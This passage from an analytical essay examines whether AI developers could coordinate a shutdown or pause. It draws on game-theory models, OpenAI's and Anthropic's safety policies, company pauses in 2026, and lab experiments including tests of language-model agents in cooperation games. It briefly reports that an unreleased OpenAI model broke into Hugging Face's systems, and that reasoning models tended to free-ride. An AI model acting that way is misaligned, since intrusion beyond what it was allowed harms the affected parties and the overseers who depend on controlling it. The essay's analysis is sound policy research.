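At a risk of 15%, two of the three actors would keep to a joint stop, but the third would restart. All three would keep to it only if the risk were above 25%.

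### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that both stop. In another game, the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter wants to stay with the hunt if the others do and go after a rabbit if they don't.

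The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that either game can arise, depending on the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. In its example, two sides can build superintelligence, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner gains W and the loser loses W, but if the winner loses control of its AI, each side instead loses D. The table gives one side's expected result with W = 1 and D = 9. At that ratio, the game changes when the risk of losing control reaches 10%.

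| What happens | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| This side continues alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both continue | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the rival continues | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. A side gains by continuing even if it is certain its rival will stop, so no amount of trust will keep both sides from continuing. At 20% it is a stag hunt, because a side that expects its rival to stop does best by stopping too.

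The harm from losing the race appears only in the last two rows, so it does not affect the threshold. The post uses this point to argue against the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. By the formula, Ash is right only if winning is at least as good as a catastrophe is bad. One reader replied that some decision-makers may see it that way, for example if they expect advanced AI to save them from ageing and death. The post's author doubted that heads of government think like this but accepted that heads of AI companies might.

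A stag hunt takes away the temptation to continue alone, but not the fear of being the only one to stop. At 20%, a side whose rival continues loses 2.60 by stopping and 1.80 by continuing. If q is the probability that the rival will stop, stopping is the better choice only if

q > (1 − p)W/(pD).

This comes to 44% at p = 20% and 90% at p = 11%. So just above the threshold, each side needs to be nearly certain that the other will stop. Inspections or a conditional pause might provide some of that assurance, and the two sides need less of it when the risk is higher.

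### Whether a worse catastrophe holds the actors back

On this reasoning, the actors should become more willing to stop as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Two recent models give opposite results on this point for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, have two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c that represents the shared danger. Speeding up alone is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) in better chances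 of winning, and mutual restraint is stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the right-hand side is 24. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma at c = 10, while at c = 40 restraint is stable, but so is a race.

In another version of the model, the race lasts for several rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Restraint can then survive even at c = 10 if countries earn more in the meantime by keeping to the normal pace. If each country sticks to one pace and the chance of AGI is 10% a round, a country must earn about 1.6 more per round at the normal pace than it would if it alone sped up. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 more, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

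*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, begins when the race is already under way. Deploying AGI costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise everyone loses D. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the prize, so the two sides expect

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves πV − I. The shared loss cancels out, so an actor prefers to lead whenever πV is larger than I, however terrible D is.

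Suppose π = 0.8, V = 30, I = 8 and D = 200. The leader expects to lose 24 and the follower 40, so each side rushes to deploy a system that it expects to harm it. If D doubles to 400, the expected losses rise to 64 and 80, but leading is still better by 16, so neither side slows down. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these figures, it runs from V = 10 to V = 60 when D is 200, and widens to V = 110 when D is 400.

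A larger D may even make the actors speed up if each thinks it is the safer one. If the leader puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, leading is better by 36 instead of 16 when D is 200, and by 56 when D is 400.

#### The assumption that divides the two models

The models differ on what happens when an actor holds back. In the RAND model, if both countries keep to the normal pace, neither incurs c. In Tan's model, if one side waits, the other deploys. Tan notes this difference, describing the RAND model as one of the period before a race, whereas in his own the rival accelerates by default.

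Each model gives the other's result if the rival behaves differently. In the RAND example, a country whose rival speeds up expects 60 − c if it does the same and 36 − c if it doesn't, so c cancels there too. If Tan's actor could count on its rival to wait, it would expect to lose 24 by not waiting and nothing by waiting, so it would wait.

We can put both into one formula. Let q now be the probability that the rival will hold off if the actor does. Then waiting is better if

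q(1 − π)D > πV − I.

The shared loss affects the actor's decision unless q is zero. With the figures above, the actor should wait if q is over 40%, or over 20% if D doubles. A worse catastrophe deters an actor more, but only in proportion to the chance that its own restraint will prevent it.

Tan's result also holds only if an actor's own system adds nothing to the danger. If a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second system brings an independent risk of the same size, the total rises to 36%. With D at 200, joining in adds 32 to the second actor's expected loss. It should stay out unless it gains more than that, even if the rival is certain to continue. Roussel and colleagues allow for a similar possibility in their two-country model, which gives each country one threshold for pausing while the other pauses and another for pausing while the other races. If both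 countries are above both thresholds, neither needs assurance that the other will pause. Abraham and colleagues list as a limit of their model that c is the same whether one country speeds up or both do.

So the right way to model the decision depends on who the actors are. If they are two or three companies that have closed models and can watch one another, q may be well above zero, and a frightening test result could lead them all to stop. Once a model's weights are public and one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, each holder can be almost sure that somebody else will continue. Stopping would then do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so evidence that it would be worse gives each holder little extra reason to stop.

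### What companies have written into their policies

If actors match the least caution they expect of others, their published policies should show it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and which safeguards it requires. In April 2025 the company added a clause about rivals. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

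The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one developer has behaved badly enough, each of the others can truthfully say that relaxing its own safeguards makes little difference. In the earlier example of five systems with risks of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%, suppose one of the most careful companies lets its risk double to 2%. If failures are independent, the combined risk rises from 15.3% to 16.1%, which the company might or might not call meaningful. If the worst system alone determines the danger, the combined risk stays at 10%, and the company easily passes the check.

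OpenAI's chief executive can also overrule the company's safety advisers, according to Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive was one of the committee's leaders when they wrote the paper. They conclude that the framework allows OpenAI to deploy more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do.

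The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached one of those thresholds, but it still referred readers to the 2025 update. Anyone relying on the clause should check whether the rewritten framework keeps it.

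According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

The company's explanation is close to the weakest-link rule. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the same passage, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral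 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Like Tan, Anthropic treats its rivals' progress as given. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Dropping such a pledge also changes what rivals expect. In the stag hunt above, at a risk of 20%, a company stops only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop. Suppose the pledge made rivals 90% sure that Anthropic would stop, and without it they are only 40% sure (both figures are invented). A rival that would have stopped now continues, although its view of the danger has not changed. If Anthropic then cites that rival as a reason to continue, it will be citing a situation it helped create. At a risk of 5%, however, the rival would have continued even with the pledge.

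These policies fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. A company that wants to continue for commercial reasons also has a motive to blame its competitors, and it would word its policy in much the same way.

### What companies have done

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work without waiting for anyone else to do so. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and there were signs that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and stopped many research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,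 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Strict matching would not predict either decision. But much of the benefit did not depend on what rivals did, because a company that secures its own models is less likely to have an accident, a theft or a scandal of its own. Safety here was therefore only partly a weakest-link good. Both companies also held back work on future models and gave themselves a way to resume. Switching off a profitable model for as long as a danger lasts would cost far more, and might protect nobody if a rival had a similar model. The pauses show that these companies will accept some competitive disadvantage without a guarantee from the others, but not how much.

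OpenAI's clause is easier to test because the company has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under the clause. If a rival releases a dangerous system with poor safeguards and OpenAI then relaxes its own, outsiders can compare the dates to see which release OpenAI matched. If OpenAI keeps its safeguards through several such releases, assuming that it will match its rivals is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

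Both companies now ask for rules that would also bind their rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It proposes shared thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards are adequate. Such thresholds would give each company the assurance that a stag hunt requires, which is that the others will stop too. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, so a rival cannot tell when OpenAI would stop or what the rival would have to do in return.

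## What experiments with groups show

Whether actors stop together depends on what each expects the others to do and on whether any of them would gain by continuing. Economists have tested both factors in lab experiments by paying people, mostly students, small sums that depend on what the whole group does. In most of the older experiments, every player has the same costs and benefits, so nobody gains by holding out. Experiments in which a player does gain by holding out are more recent and come mainly from climate research.

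### Pairs, threes and fifteens

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested Hirshleifer's theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They compared the weakest-link and best-shot rules with the ordinary rule, under which contributions add up. Some players took turns, and others chose at the same time. The theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The reason is easiest to see when two players take turns. Under the weakest-link rule, the second player will match the first player's contribution, up to the amount worth paying for, so the first has good reason to give. Under the best-shot rule, the first can give nothing and leave the second to pay for everything.

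The results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when players took turns, but players who chose at the same time moved only part of the way towards the predicted outcome. The best-shot result implies that shutting down one copy of a model may lead other holders to start their own, if they had left it idle only because somebody else was already running it.

Larger groups did much worse. The standard experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, who put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without consulting the others and then learned the lowest choice in the group. A student's pay for the round, in dollars, was

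0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone else chose 7, a student would earn 10 cents less by choosing 6, so nobody would have a reason to choose a lower number. Nearly a third of the students began with 7, and only two began with 1. But the lowest choice soon fell to 1 in every group, and by the tenth round almost three quarters of the students were choosing 1.

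The payoffs help to explain the collapse. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, while choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everybody else also chooses 7 and 10 cents if anybody chooses 1. As in the earlier shutdown example, cooperating is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will cooperate. With 14 others who decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to choose 7, whereas in a pair the one partner need only be 50% likely to do so.

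Two variations support this explanation. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, nearly everyone chose 7, which suggests that the students understood the game and were willing to cooperate. When students played repeatedly with the same partner, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there. According to Gillet and Van Vugt, an economist and a psychologist, Hirshleifer's hopeful prediction also holds well with three players, and difficulties begin in larger groups. Two or three companies with closed models might therefore manage to stop together where fifteen independent hosts could not, as long as none of the companies gained by continuing.

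The cost of cooperating matters as well as the size of the group. Goeree and Holt found that people in groups of two and three chose lower efforts when effort cost more, although in theory any effort level was still stable if everyone chose it. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) varied both cost and size in a repeated game, and each had a large effect. With the cost held at $9, doubling the group from two players to four cut first-round cooperation to 3.5%.

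Members of a group can also learn to trust one another if they start with little at stake. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), each player chose whether to put in a fixed stake. If everyone did, each got back double, but if anyone refused, the others lost what they had put in. Groups whose stakes rose in small steps cooperated better at high stakes than groups that started with high stakes or jumped to them. AI companies could perhaps practise with short joint pauses, though they would have little time to do so if a system were already dangerous.

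Economists disagree about how discouraging these results are. One survey of the laboratory work concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in experiments and outside them. The fall in groups of fifteen happened among people who could not talk, had no target and were told only the group's lowest choice. Changing any of these conditions might change the result.

### Known targets and public promises

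In an experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics, 580 students played in groups of ten. Each group had a target, and its members could make promises. Each student had 20 tokens. In the weakest-link version, all ten students lost €15 if any one of them contributed fewer tokens than the target. Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, less a small return that everyone received on every token. In the summed version, only the group's total had to reach the target, so one member could make up for another who contributed too little.

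In some groups, the students knew the target was 15 tokens each. In others, they knew only that it lay within a range. Before contributing, each student announced how much they intended to give, but the announcement was not binding. The table gives the average chance that a group would reach its target.

| Target per person | Everyone must reach it | Only the total must reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
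| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

When the target was known, the weakest-link groups did better than the summed groups. Even a little uncertainty about the target halved the weakest-link groups' chances of success, but it had no clear effect on the summed groups.

The average contribution barely changed when the target became uncertain, but a small minority caused the damage. When the target lay between 10 and 20 tokens, 5% of the students in the weakest-link groups gave nothing. By the earlier formula, if 5% of people are unwilling, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. In the experiment, 40% of the groups included someone who gave too little to meet even the lowest possible target.

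Promises helped a great deal. The same students had first played one round in different groups without making announcements. With a known target, 30% of the weakest-link groups succeeded in that round, compared with 90% when students made promises. When the target was known, 77% of the students gave exactly what they had promised. Under the weakest-link rule, students rarely gain by breaking such a promise.

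Uncertainty about the target can do harm under the summed rule too. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that every group that knew the target reached it, and that uncertainty generally made success less likely. Uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know the odds of the possible targets. Groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

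"Switch off every copy" is a clear target, but "scale back until the system is safe" is more like the uncertain target, since actors may disagree about whether it allows a weaker version, a private test or an altered copy. The students in Vienna, however, all faced the same costs and the same loss. The researchers left for later work what happens when some members of a weakest-link group have less to gain than others, as is usual in a shutdown.

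### When one player wants more than the rest

A free driver is an actor that can cheaply impose its preferred level of an activity on everyone, so the actor that wants the most of it sets the level. The economist Martin Weitzman developed the idea for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One country could probably afford to do this alone, and countries that wanted less cooling would have to accept the result.

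Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the idea with 144 students at the University of Bologna. They paired the students into teams, and each team acted as one country, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. A team received 150 tokens a round and could produce up to 15 units. Its earnings were

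150 − 4gᵢ − 10 × |G − Gᵢ*|.

Here gᵢ is the team's own production, G is the group's total and Gᵢ* is the total the team prefers. In a group of six teams, two wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. The group's combined earnings are highest when the total is 6. But from there, a team that wants 10 can spend 4 tokens on another unit and gain 10 by moving the total closer to its ideal. Such a team will keep adding units until the total reaches 10, and the teams that want less cannot lower it.

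In the experiment, the total averaged 9.8. The teams that wanted 10, the free drivers, accounted for 86% of production and earned about 65% more than those that wanted 2. Together, the six teams earned 82% of what they could have. These results almost exactly matched the theoretical prediction, and the free drivers did not start to hold back over fifteen rounds of playing together.

In *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of the experiment with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. Students played as individuals in groups of three, with new partners and newly assigned preferences every round, and some groups had unequal numbers of tokens. The total in the basic version averaged 10.0 units, but the free driver produced only 64% of it. The other two players, who should have produced nothing, together produced 3.6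 units. Unequal numbers of tokens lowered the average total slightly, to 9.2.

One version of the Wyoming experiment especially resembles a shutdown decision because it used the best-shot rule. The average level was 9.5. The player with the strongest preference made the highest choice in 221 of 260 groups (85%). The others still spent tokens on production that had no effect on the level.

The comparison with AI has two limits. A player who wants 10 is guaranteed a gain by pushing the level up, while an actor that keeps a dangerous AI system running risks ruining itself as well. A country can cool the planet by a little or a lot, but a single copy of an AI system may be enough to cause the whole catastrophe. Even so, these are the best experiments available on actors with conflicting preferences, and in both, the most eager player largely got the level it wanted.

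#### Undoing what the free driver does

Both research teams also ran versions in which players could produce negative units, which cancelled other players' production. The climate equivalent would be warming the planet on purpose. With this option, the total in the groups of six in Bologna averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level for the group.

But the total varied widely around the average. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. Earnings fell to 34% of the possible amount, half of what theory predicted and far below the 82% that groups earned when players could not counteract each other. Players wasted tokens cancelling one another's efforts, but they lost about twice as much by misjudging what the others would do and missing the target. Cherry and colleagues found a similar pattern, with groups earning between about 25% and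 50% of the possible amount.

The free drivers' average earnings fell the most, from 115 tokens to 23, while those of the teams that wanted the least fell from 70 to 33. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a negative unit may be sabotage of another actor's computers. A threat of sabotage might deter an actor that foresaw such losses, but the players in the experiment could see the losses and kept fighting for fifteen rounds.

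#### Paying the free driver to hold back

If the free driver gains less than the others lose, the others could pay it to stop and leave everyone better off. *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 264 students, including 72 whose results had already been used in the first study.

The payoffs easily allow a deal that leaves every team better off. If the total in a group of six falls from 10 to 6, each of the two free drivers loses 32 tokens, even after saving on production. The other four teams gain 40 each, or 160 together, and would need to pay the free drivers only a little over 64. No single team would pay that much for a benefit of 40, so at least two have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others did.

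When teams could make any offer, the total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, a difference that could be due to chance. A simpler scheme limited offers to a few standard amounts, shared the money equally between the two free drivers and paid them only if both held back. The total fell to 8.2 under this scheme, and earnings rose from 82% to 88% of the possible amount. Deals still went through only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in pairs. Many offers were too small or required too much in return, and free drivers turned down some that would have made them better off.

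The table summarizes these results. In every case, a total of 6 is best for the group, but the free driver wants 10.

| Experiment | Players or teams in a group | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Abatayo and colleagues, basic version | 6 | 9.8 |
| Cherry and colleagues, contributions added up | 3 | 10.0 |
| Cherry and colleagues, best-shot rule | 3 | 9.5 |
| Ghidoni and colleagues, any offers allowed | 6 | 9.5 |
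| Ghidoni and colleagues, standard offers | 6 | 8.2 |

### Honest mistakes

All the players in these games knew exactly what they wanted, so the results do not bear on the unilateralist's curse. There seems to be no direct laboratory test of the curse, and the closest evidence comes from the voting and jury experiments described earlier.

A laboratory study of committees gives some reason for hope. Members had private information about the right decision and some personal stake in how they voted. When the committee needed unanimity, they reported their information more truthfully, paid more attention to one another's messages and were more likely to reach the best decision. A shutdown also needs unanimity, but committee members share one decision, whereas an actor with its own copy of the AI system can keep running it whatever the others decide.

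A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give each player an imprecise estimate of a prize's value to the whole group, which might be negative, and let any single player accept the prize for everyone. Comparing groups of one, five and fifteen would show how quickly bad acceptances increase with group size and whether players learn to hold back.

### AI agents as players

Companies already let AI systems act for them, so it matters how those systems play these games. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight language models in groups of ten. In their weakest-link game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. The models came close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time, whereas large human groups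 usually sink towards low effort in this game.

The same models did very badly when individual and group interests conflicted. In another game, each of ten players could take up to 10 units from a common pool of 100. A unit was worth 1 to the player that took it, while a unit left in the pool was worth 3, shared equally among all the players. The group did best if nobody took anything, but each player gained 0.7 for every unit it took. The models came close to the best outcome only 0.5% of the time.

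Larger models cooperated more, and so did models instructed to consider what the other players were thinking. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size, but they tried only a narrow range. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The groups also consisted of copies of the same model, which are much more alike than rival companies, so none of the ten players was likely to be far less cautious than the rest.

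Other experiments had mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tended to become free riders in games where players' contributions were added together, although Kumar and colleagues found no such difference on average. Some ordinary models in the 2025 experiments contributed as much as people did. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, and people gave 18.3. But people enforced cooperation mostly by punishing free riders, while the models tended to reward contributors. Rewards may do little to restrain an actor that earns more by not cooperating.

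*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and models in groups of 2 to 17 that had to coordinate using only feedback about the group as a whole. People clearly improved from one game to the next, but the models hardly learned. If AI agents managed copies of a system for different owners, they might not get better at coordinating a joint pause after a failed attempt.

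### From students to companies and governments

The sums in these experiments were tiny. Students in Bologna earned about €20 for two hours, and the most that anyone could earn in a round of the Texas researchers' minimum-effort game was $1.30. A company that switches off its main product might lose billions. The ratio between costs and benefits probably matters for such a company too, since making cooperation more expensive reduced it in several experiments. The effect of very large stakes is harder to predict, because they increase the temptation to keep the product running but also give managers a reason to hire people who think the problem through.

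Organisations may also act more selfishly than individuals. Free drivers deciding in teams of two in Bologna accounted for 86% of production, compared with 64% for those deciding alone in Wyoming. Abatayo and colleagues used teams partly because economists generally find them more rational than individuals. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison proves little. Still, a board that answers to investors is probably less likely than a student to give up money out of kindness.

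In other respects, the experiments gave players fewer ways to restrain one another than real actors have. Companies and governments can talk for months, inspect one another's computers and sign contracts, while most of the players could not communicate with the other side. A government can also fine or seize a company that keeps a dangerous system running. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that the threat of military action might restrain a free driver, but their game did not include that threat.

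A shutdown has to last, so it resembles a game with many rounds, and the groups of fifteen show how quickly a promising start can decay. The comparison is imperfect, because those students lost a few cents in a bad round and then started again with the same chances as before. In the Bologna game, too, the result of one round did not carry over to the next, and players who had misjudged one another got better with experience.

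No experiment can reproduce the irreversible loss a catastrophe would bring. Real actors might be more careful than students because they fear a catastrophe, or they might refuse to believe in a danger they have never seen. So the 90% success rate of the groups in Vienna is not a reliable estimate of the chance that ten AI companies would keep a promise to stop.

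## Deciding whether to stop when others may continue

A cautious actor usually has to decide before it knows what the others will do. If the others have copies of the same model and one running copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, stopping alone does not directly reduce the danger.

A company that stops alone does reduce the combined risk when each company runs its own system and the risks add up. In the earlier illustration of five independent systems, the combined risk falls from 15.3% to 14.4% if a company with a 1% risk switches off its system. It would fall to 5.9% if the company with the 10% risk switched off instead, but the companies most inclined to stop are often those whose systems pose the least risk.

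Stopping by itself lowers the combined risk by less than one percentage point, so the outcome depends mostly on how others react. If the careful company's customers and engineers move to the worst company, and the extra business raises the risk there from 10% to 10.9%, the combined risk returns to 15.3%. If the worst company instead halves its risk out of shame, the combined risk drops to 9.7%.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

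In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The heads of the other largest AI companies also endorsed a slower pace. A company can sincerely make such a statement even if it would slow down only if the others did. Rivals could therefore learn from the statements what each company wanted for the industry, but not what it would do alone.

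Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, but it can't take the other two without partners.

On 30 November Amodei announced the more costly measure described earlier, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model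 that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models the training delay and estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the estimate, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that the company continues its research and development during the delay, so researchers can test new methods and improve existing models, then use what they learn in the delayed run. A company that also stopped its research would lose much more time.

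By the same modelling, the 14-day wait would have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research. It would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with each new model and holds back the use of AI to speed up research, whereas the training delay happens once. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. That generously assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that these figures are medians of wide distributions.

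None of these measures switches off a running system. While Anthropic delayed its next model, its existing models kept serving customers, so its value in the shutdown notation stayed at 0. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker explains that the United States and China could slow the training of new systems and still run the chatbots people already use. A training delay does nothing about a model that is already dangerous, though it can postpone the dangers of future ones.

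### A signal about the danger

People tend to discount companies' warnings about their own products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists common suspicions that AI companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander thinks all of these are clearly false. He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Still, a government that shares these suspicions will learn little from another warning.

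A costly shutdown is harder to dismiss than a warning. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous (all figures here are invented). It believes the company would warn about a dangerous system 90% of the time and a safe one 60% of the time. A warning then raises the government's estimate only to 14%. If it believes the company would shut down a dangerous system 60% of the time but a safe one only 5% of the time, a shutdown raises the estimate from 10% to 57%.

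The signal is weaker if the company might have stopped anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If companies pause for convenience like this 30% of the time when nothing is wrong, the government's estimate rises only to 18%. Another reader replied that faking a pause after announcing it so publicly would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

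Anthropic said that no incident had caused its delay, so rivals learned that it had raised its standards, but not that it had found something wrong with a model they might be copying. A company that stops because of a test result gives others more reason to re-examine their own systems.

Governments can also send signals of this kind. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race no matter what, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

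### Assurance for actors who are waiting

Some actors may already believe the system is dangerous and be waiting for someone else to stop first. In the stag hunt with a 20% risk, a company stops if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to stop, so seeing the rival stop first could be enough to make it stop too.

With more than two actors, the effect of one stopping depends on how many others each remaining actor needs to see stop first. Suppose company A is willing to stop alone, B will stop once one other company has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. If A stops, B follows, then C, D and E, and the system is off. But if B needs to see two others stop first, nobody follows A and the system keeps running, although the five companies are almost as willing to stop as before. A therefore needs to know which company would stop next and what that company is waiting to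 see, because the average attitude in the industry poorly predicts whether others will follow.

The others also have to believe that the stop is real. In an older Effective Altruism Forum debate, *ai pause will likely backfire*, one participant argued that a lone halt is "not credible without assurances" and gives an advantage to the least responsible actors. Customers notice at once when a company withdraws a chatbot, but outsiders cannot easily see whether it has stopped training a model. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that training has stopped.

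Assurance has the opposite effect on a rival that would profit from continuing alone, because the rival learns that it may get the chance to do so.

### Time lost to less careful rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic repeated its warning that unilateral slowdowns could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) gives an economic version of this argument. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training or by delaying when something looks risky, but both are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

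The argument depends on how long the lead is. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week training delay would use up only an eighth to a quarter of that lead, but about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. These fractions overstate the loss if research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week training delay sets progress back only a few days, so Anthropic would lose little, but the delay would also do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous systems.

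The harm from losing the lead also depends on how much safer the careful company really is. One of StanislavKrym's readers imagined a company that sees about an 80% chance of things going right if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, and about 60% if a rival does. If we also assume, for illustration, that the company has a 50% chance of being first and that a general stop gives a 95% chance of a good outcome, then continuing gives a 70% chance. Stopping gives only 60% if the rival continues, so to match the 70%, the company's decision to stop would have to raise the chance of a general stop by about 29 percentage points. If the chance of a good outcome when the company is first is really 65% rather than 80%, about 7 points would be enough.

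A leading company may also influence its rivals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that rivals then copy the speed as well as the safety, and that Amodei concedes the method still works from second place. If so, a company could slow down somewhat without giving up all its influence.

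### Research moved to safety

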